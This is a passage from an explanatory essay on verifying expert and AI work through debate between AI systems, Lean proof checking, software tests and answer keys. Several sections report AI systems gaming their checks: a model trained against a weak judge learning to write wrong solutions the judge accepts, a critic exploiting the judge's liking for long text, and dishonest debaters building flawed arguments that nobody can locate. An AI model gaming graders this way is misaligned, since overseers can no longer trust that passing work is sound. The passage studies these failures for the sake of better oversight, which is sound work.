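Zubeldia and colleagues left out questions of whether a paper is new or important, whether its experiments are adequate, whether it lacks a necessary comparison, and whether it interprets its results sensibly. They explain that these are much harder to measure and generally have no agreed right answer. Whether the heart-failure memo should have relied on a blood marker is a question of this kind.

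The human studies provide little evidence about these judgments either. The *BMJ* experiments counted errors in methods, and the trials of statisticians and checklists scored the quality of reporting. These studies give editors good reason to have programs check the arithmetic and somebody with time for it go through the reporting checklist, but they don't show that experts do well at the remaining checks.

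AI systems may even do better than experts at some of this work. King and Worthington found that AI reviews of journal articles beat those of well-paid experts, and they compared whole reviews, including matters that the planted-error tests leave out. But someone has to decide which review is better, and a judge who shares a reviewer's mistaken view of a blood marker will prefer the review that repeats it.

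## Whether a non-expert can judge expert work with help from AI

That judge might choose better if another AI system argued against the blood marker. The judge would then only have to recognize the mistake, not find it. Researchers have tried helping judges with advice from a single AI system, with written critiques, and with *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge.

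### How a debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one system has written a large change to a program and another reviews it:

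1. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author goes through the function's steps on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a function from a software library.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the program runs on a different version of the library.

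The judge now only has to look up a version number. That check doesn't show that the rest of the program works. But if the reviewer is good at its job and chose its best objection, the failure of that objection is evidence that there was no better one.

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how much work this can save. Suppose a system states how many primes there are among the first 2³⁰ (about a billion) whole numbers, and must also state how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the first system has to divide that half in the same way. After 30 halvings one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 30 additions and tested one number instead of about a billion.

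Debate between AI systems works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to give answers that hold up wherever the opponent looks, while an honest system can answer every challenge with the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim that lying is harder as a hypothesis that needs testing on real people and questions.

The judge also has to hear the whole debate. In another example from the paper, one system recommends a vacation in Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds better at first. The first system then points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge could have chosen either place, depending on when they stopped listening.

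The judge also needs to see some evidence that is beyond dispute. If two systems argue about how a coin landed and nobody shows the judge the coin, the judge learns nothing. Similarly, a manager judging a debate about the heart-failure memo would need access to the trial reports.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, the opponent has to know which half is wrong. But a debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran into this problem in 2020, when they had people debate physics questions. The dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both sides know is flawed, though neither can find the flaw.

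A simple illustration uses a number hundreds of digits long that is not prime. A computer can quickly prove this without finding the number's factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that the number is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. The debater can keep splitting the range into smaller ones, and almost every piece the judge examines will be sound.

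A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. The debater picks a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After many rounds, the argument probably includes several false claims, which together can support a false answer.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, and each had about 30 steps when it was less than half filled in. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single step. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater vouch for a complicated argument and the other say it probably contains a mistake somewhere.

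Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers even when they couldn't write a reasonably short argument for them that a layperson could check. For example, a cardiologist may distrust a blood marker after seeing many similar ones fail, without being able to prove that this one will. This supports the view that experts should keep doing the checks that require judgment.

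### Estimating where the flaw might be

In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring the honest system to be able to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. A person then has to judge only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. For a legal contract, that could mean reading a few sentences. But writing out the whole argument can be a lot of work, since a program's author, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

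Their newer method, prover-estimator debate, doesn't require this. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the steps:

1. One system, the *prover*, splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

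The prover gains points if an estimate is wrong in the direction the prover named and loses points if the estimate is wrong in the other direction. The scoring also penalizes an estimator if its probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with its probability for the claim they support.

Suppose a false claim rests on 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither system knows which. The estimator rejects the claim but gives each step a 99% chance of being true. These estimates fit together, because 100 steps with a 1% chance of error each will contain one error on average. The prover picks a step, says that 99% is too low, and a person judges the step. If the step is true, the prover gains 0.01, the gap between 99% and 100%. If it is false, the prover loses 0.99. Its average gain is

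0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

so hiding the flaw earns the prover nothing, and the estimator never has to find it.

But a dishonest estimator could give the same estimates for a sound argument. Each estimate would be off by only one percentage point, so the estimator would be penalized very little for rejecting a true claim. To guarantee that a true claim can win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a *stable* argument, one that small errors in the subclaims can't overturn. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

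For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least 10 of the 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so ρ is 40/10, or 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the studies tend to err together. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

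The method rejects a true claim if the prover has no stable argument for it, so it risks false alarms to avoid missed errors. Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving that the method doesn't solve the original problem, because it excludes every argument in which all the steps have to be correct. Mathematical proofs are arguments of this kind, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that systems could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the new method for claims that rest on evidence.

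The prover also has to be able to give the right answers to its own subclaims. The estimator needs about the same abilities as the prover and somewhat more computing power. In the proof, the computing power it needs grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split. The guarantee applies only to the average over many questions, so an individual debate can still reach a wrong answer. An early version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

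The heart-failure memo's recommendation depends on a single judgment about a blood marker. The memo could still meet the stability condition, because a mistake in that judgment would be easy to locate. But unless the systems could split the judgment into simpler claims, the manager would have to decide at the end of the debate whether the marker is suitable.

### What debate did for human judges

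In most early experiments, debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as a long story that they could quote from but the judge couldn't read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In its own debates, judges could ask questions, and they were more accurate than judges who had a single adviser. The advantage shrank when judges could read the text, so some of it probably came from being shown the right passage. In other studies, AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, although the critiques sometimes included invented problems.

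Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on subjects that people were unlikely to know. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. They recruited 507 people online and divided them among five versions of the experiment. In the main version, each person:

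1. Chose the statement that seemed true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. Read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, with three turns apiece and at most 100 words per turn.
3. Chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

In another version, people questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

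| What the judges had | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with group votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first and last rows are statistically significant, but the other two changes could be due to chance.

After a debate, single judges were still wrong about four times in ten, while guessing would be wrong half the time. The percentages in the first row fit a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so that row alone doesn't show that judges who have read a debate do better than guessing. The 63.0% in the second row suggests that they do, but not by much. The debate group also started 10 points below the adviser group, which left it more room to improve, and the 9-point gap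 between their final scores could be due to chance.

The weighted votes come from a reanalysis of judgments that people had already made, and 65.3% is the share of groups that were right. Using this method in practice would mean paying several people to read each debate. Having them discuss it would probably not help, since accuracy after group discussion was 62.2%, slightly lower than before.

Judges' confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. After a debate, 28% of judgments had a confidence rating of 85 or higher, and 75% of those were right. An organization could accept these judgments and send the rest to an expert, but a quarter of the ones it accepted would be wrong.

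Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them. The task was simpler than checking a memo, because people chose between only two statements and knew that one was false. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a similar design for claims about COVID-19, and its judges had no access to the scientific articles the systems cited. People improved less in that study, though they started from a higher level.

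### What people do with a single adviser

An adviser that often defends the false statement is a poor stand-in for real AI systems, which are usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) let the AI choose its own answers. In a preliminary experiment, an old OpenAI model answered about 75% of a set of difficult questions correctly. People who could talk to it got about 69% right, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers got about 73%, which isn't detectably different from the AI alone. A manager who always accepted the AI's answer would have done at least as well as either group.

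In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answers and could research them online for as long as they liked. Half also received questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research, but this guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong, so people can rely too much on AI even after trying to check its answers.

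Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 study in which people talking to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, accuracy was highest when people didn't talk to the model. They suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted the model's. People who do this can outperform both the model and people working alone without catching any of the model's errors on unfamiliar subjects.

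### When AI judges benefit from a critic

Having AI models judge debates would save even more human time. Carro and colleagues tried this with their statements and got mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, too large a drop to be due to chance. Accuracy changed by about three points or less for three other large models.

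*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer defend its solution without a critic.

The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often the judge had done some checking of its own when it reached a correct verdict.

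| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
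| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and the last two changes could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarizing it. In the first three pairs, which met both conditions, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The last two pairs met neither condition. Five pairs are too few to show that this pattern holds generally or to separate the effects of the two conditions.

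Both papers report that debate helps some AI judges and not others, although their titles seem to contradict each other. The tasks explain part of the difference. A critic who says that a program fails on a certain input gives the judge something specific to check. Carro and colleagues' judges had to choose between two accounts of the facts and could test little in either. Their AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain from a debate and could be talked out of a correct answer.

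The two studies also used different rules. Carro and colleagues made one system defend a false statement in every debate, while Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with a correct solution. A checker who wants to know whether the heart-failure memo is sound would be better off with a critic that is allowed to agree with it.

A full debate may not be necessary. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further replies made no measurable difference. But the study had no human judges, and its tasks had definite answers.

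### When the systems learn to win

A judge who assesses today's AI systems accurately may do worse once developers train new systems on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's real accuracy fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

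When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for longer text. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits also keep the critic from explaining complicated objections. An objection to a blood marker, for example, could easily take more than 150 words.

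### The part of an expert's job that debate replaces

Debate is best at replacing an expert's search for faults. A critic with drug A's old laboratory code could identify the sixth trial, which the memo omits. The manager could then open the trial and confirm the omission about as easily as the mistake behind citation 23.

For the blood marker, the critic might cite another drug that lowered the same marker without keeping patients out of hospital. The manager could check that as well. But the system defending the memo might reply that the other drug had harmful side effects, so its failure is weak evidence about the marker. Both statements could be true, and a cardiologist would have to decide how much the other drug's failure matters. The debate would still have saved most of the cardiologist's time, because they would have one question to answer instead of a memo with 40 citations to check.

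The manager could also reject the memo for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most experiments of this kind record whether the judge's verdict was right, but not whether the judge found the real fault. If a critic persuaded the manager to reject the memo because of the wrong patient total, such an experiment would record a success, even though nobody had questioned the blood marker.

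Experts are also needed to test whether a critic is good enough. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before relying on it. For programs, a set of tests can supply the right answers. For medical memos, an expert has to assemble examples with known faults, including some as hard to spot as a poorly chosen blood marker.

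## What passing a test or a proof checker leaves unchecked

Tests can show whether a critic is right about a program, and a proof checker can do the same for a mathematical proof. Fatigue and clever arguments don't affect the results of either. But both compare the work with a standard that somebody wrote, so work that passes can still be wrong if the standard doesn't match what its author meant.

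### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the *kernel*. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe the design as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. An AI system can find a proof by any method, including guessing, as long as it writes out every step. The kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from Lean's rules.

An accepted proof can still mislead in a few ways, but programs can guard against most of them. The proof might contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, or add an assumption, and a program can search for both. The kernel might have a bug, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, mentions a recent one. Running several independently written kernels makes it less likely that a bug will let a false proof through. The AI system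 might replace the theorem with an easier one. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, prevents this by keeping the theorem in one file and the proof in another, with a list of permitted assumptions.

Someone still has to decide whether the theorem in the first file is the intended one. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) explains that Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not whether the statement means what its author thinks.

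Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is to say that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy the equation for such n. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

This mistake is harmless to someone trying to prove the theorem, because Lean will reject any proof of a false statement. But it could badly mislead someone looking for a counterexample, because Lean would accept three zeros as a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

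### Who checked the invariant subspace result

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a Claude model's solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is about Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space with lengths and angles. A bounded linear operator moves the points of this space, preserves addition and scaling, and stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. A subspace is a flat slice through the origin, like a line or plane in ordinary space, and it is *invariant* if the operator never moves a point out of it.

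The question was whether every such operator has a *closed* invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. A closed subspace contains every point that its own points get arbitrarily close to. Claude built an operator with no closed invariant subspace other than those two, so the answer is no.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) makes it possible to see who checked which part:

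| Who or what | What they did |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers | Read and confirmed Claude's argument, and improved its presentation |
| Three separately written proof checkers | Confirmed that the proof follows from Lean's three standard assumptions |
| Go Check Yourself, a website that audits such results | Ran those checkers on a fresh copy, and compared each term in the formal statement with the original problem |
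| Cătălin Badea, a mathematician | Published a step-by-step explanation of the construction |
| Journal reviewers | Had not finished as of December 6 |

The proof checkers covered 55,855 definitions and intermediate results, far more than a person would want to read. Comparing the statement with the problem was a much smaller job but required knowledge of the subject.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

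The word "closed" shows how much can depend on a small part of a statement. Without it, every operator T on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has an invariant subspace of the required kind, and the proof is short:

1. Pick any point x other than the origin, and apply T repeatedly to get x, Tx, T²x and so on.
2. Let M be the set of all finite sums of multiples of these points. M is a subspace.
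3. T keeps M inside itself. For example, it turns 3x + 2Tx into 3Tx + 2T²x, which is also in M.
4. M contains x, so it is more than the origin.
5. M is not the whole space, because finite sums of multiples of a single list of points can never fill an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. This is a consequence of a standard result, the Baire category theorem.

The proof doesn't settle the original problem because M may not be closed. Adding the points that M gets arbitrarily close to can fill the whole space, and with Claude's operator it does for every x.

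Go Check Yourself wrote a version of this argument in Lean, and Lean accepted it. An AI system working from a statement without "closed" could therefore have produced a valid proof of the opposite answer. The website also deleted "closed" from Claude's theorem, and Claude's proof no longer passed.

Other small changes would have made the problem easy or old:

| Change to the statement | What a proof checker would then accept |
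|---|---|
| Leave out "closed" | A short proof that every operator has an invariant subspace |
| Leave out "infinite-dimensional" | A trivial counterexample, because a one-dimensional space has no subspaces except the origin and itself |
| Replace Hilbert space with Banach space, which has lengths but not necessarily angles | A counterexample that mathematicians have known since the 1980s |

Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, a formal statement of the question, requires the space to have at least two dimensions, which rules out the trivial counterexample. A careful student could notice if this requirement were missing. It would be harder to notice that the problem had been stated for Banach spaces instead of Hilbert spaces, because the proof would be correct and difficult. A reader would have to know that Per Enflo and Charles Read had already built operators on Banach spaces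 with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace.

### When the statement runs to thousands of lines

The invariant subspace statement is fairly easy to check because it uses terms that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already defines, and experts have carefully checked those definitions. Other theorems need new definitions, and a mistake in one changes what the theorem means without changing the wording of its final line.

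Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. A recent formal proof by the company Axiom covers the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to state the classification are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list.

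Buzzard thinks the proof itself is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the true group would probably be missing from the list, and the statement would be false and impossible to prove. A proof is less likely to reveal a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally covered every finite group, the classification would be easy to prove but uninformative.

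A formal proof may also cover less than its paper. In October, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its results, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. For many of the other papers, nobody has yet done all the checks Buzzard recommends, although he has no reason to think any would fail.

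Writing formal proofs has become much faster. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that translating a 145-page research paper into Lean took about 36 hours. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to check the code, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

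People can now get formal proofs in fields they don't know. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, asked Claude to formalize a relative's paper on financial mathematics and had a completed proof of more than 100,000 lines three weeks later. Traytel is an expert on proof software but admits to being "quite clueless" about financial mathematics. The software can check the steps, but someone who knows the field has to confirm that the rather complex main theorem matches the one in the paper.

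That job takes less skill than writing formal proofs, and people can practice it. Liehr and colleagues had an AI model translate the same theorem into Lean twice, once correctly and once with a subtle mistake, and their group tried to tell which was which. They found this an effective way to learn, but did not measure how often people caught the mistake.

A formal proof doesn't necessarily validate the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI system asked to translate a flawed proof may change its meaning until the proof checker Lean accepts it. The paper argues that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. A theorem needs only one valid proof, so such a mismatch doesn't count against the result, but it matters to a mathematician who wants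 to reuse a step from the written version.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, even with help from some very powerful hypothetical devices. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all texts, but it doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking a particular statement.

### Code that passes its tests

Software tests miss cases that nobody thought to include, and they also leave out much of what matters to *maintainers*, the developers who decide which changes go into a shared program. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, has twice compared test results with human review.

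METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's work passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR read some of the work and found none of it ready to use. According to METR's summary of the study, the problems were with test coverage, formatting and general code quality. The study used only 18 tasks, and one of the researchers advises against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

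The later study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder. METR (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the pass rate. They objected to poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failures in the main function that the tests had missed.

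These agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The rejected changes may have needed only small repairs.

The tests were still useful. Suppose 60 of 100 changes pass and maintainers would accept 30 of those. If the tests reject no good changes, a maintainer who reads only the 60 that pass reads two changes for each good one. Without the tests, the maintainer would read more than three. More of the remaining work could also be automated, since a program can check formatting and measure how much of the code the tests run. It is harder to write a rule that checks whether the code will be easy to understand and change in three years.

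Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that developers often write tests for one specific change, which makes those tests too strict as a general standard. For example, a test might require an exact error message that wasn't in the task description and fail a solution that words it differently.

### When the answer key is wrong

This should be less of a problem for answer keys, at least when every question has one right answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. They turned the answers into numbers that would be hard to guess, so that checking could be mechanical.

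They first concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had gotten several problems wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every case where the specialists corrected such an error, Astra's answer was right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other problems did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one number could be correct.

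Older physics tests had many more faults. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine apparent model errors on six of them:

| What was at fault | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question or the reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| The grader, which rejected a correct answer | 95 | 31% |
| The model | 19 | 6% |

One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the same quantity was written as √6P/18 in the answer key. Finding that fault takes only algebra. It takes a physicist to notice that another question did not specify which of two conventions to use for a magnetic system, and that the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

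As a model improves, its disagreements with an answer key are more likely to come from errors in the key. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, the model's mistakes are independent of the key's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. If the model is wrong half the time, it is right in only about 5% of its disagreements with the key, but if it is wrong 2% of the time, it is right in about 71% of them.

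With such a model, an expert would need to review only about 69 disagreements per 1,000 questions. But this would miss questions where the model's answer and the key contain the same mistake. On four of the six tests, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so their audit could find correct answers marked wrong, but not wrong answers marked correct. On the other two tests, the physicists reviewed questions regardless of whether the model had answered correctly. In one of these tests, 30 of the 50 questions needed repair or removal.

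### Training against a known check

Ansari and colleagues warn that training a model on faulty answer keys could reinforce wrong answers and penalize correct reasoning. Even an accurate check can become less useful once developers train a system to pass it.

Suppose 30 of every 100 pieces of work contain a fault that the check detects, and another 10 contain a fault that it misses. The check catches three quarters of the faulty work. Developers then reward the system for passing the check until only one piece in 100 has a detectable fault. The other 10 are still faulty, because the training did nothing to discourage those faults. The share of work that fails the check has fallen from 30% to 1%, but the check now catches only one in 11 faulty pieces.

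The hidden faults may also become more common if they make passing easier. This happened in Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, where the judge's scores kept rising while the model's real accuracy fell.

A system might also learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards. This is hard to observe in ordinary training, because a system that aims for a high score will usually do the same thing as one that aims to help its users. Their behavior differs only when the highest-scoring work is not the most helpful to users.

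Passing a check is weaker evidence of good work when a system aims for a high score, especially if it can tell what the check rewards. If developers trained the system that wrote the heart-failure memo to satisfy a cardiologist's checklist, it might learn to include a paragraph on hospital stays while still ranking the drugs by the blood marker.

### Hidden tests, changing criteria and audits

Keeping some tests secret prevents a system from memorizing the answers or writing code that handles only the known cases. But secret tests miss problems their writers didn't think of. SWE-bench doesn't show agents the tests that decide their scores, and maintainers still rejected about half of the work that passed.

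Secret tests also become less informative as developers use them to choose between versions of a system. Suppose 20 versions would each pass 80% of all possible tests, and developers try each on a different random set of 100. The best score will be about 87% on average, through luck. Running the chosen version on new tests would reveal that its score was inflated, but someone has to write those tests.

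Developers can also change which criteria they use from one round to the next, so that a system can't concentrate on a few of them. If an expert has written 50 criteria and developers check each piece of work against a random 10, the system has to satisfy all 50 to be sure of passing. Rotation saves checking time, but it doesn't detect faults that all 50 criteria miss. Finding those requires new criteria, which usually take more of an expert's time.

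Experts can read a sample of the work that passed, which may reveal faults that nobody thought to check for, such as a missing condition in a theorem. This takes a lot of reading when such faults are rare. If 2% of passed work has a serious fault, an expert has to read 149 pieces to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, or 299 if the expert notices only half the faults.

If developers add each fault they find in an audit to the standard, the system will probably make that mistake less often, but the expanded standard becomes another known check to train against. To learn how much the standard still misses, they need to keep some audits out of training and not use them to choose between versions.
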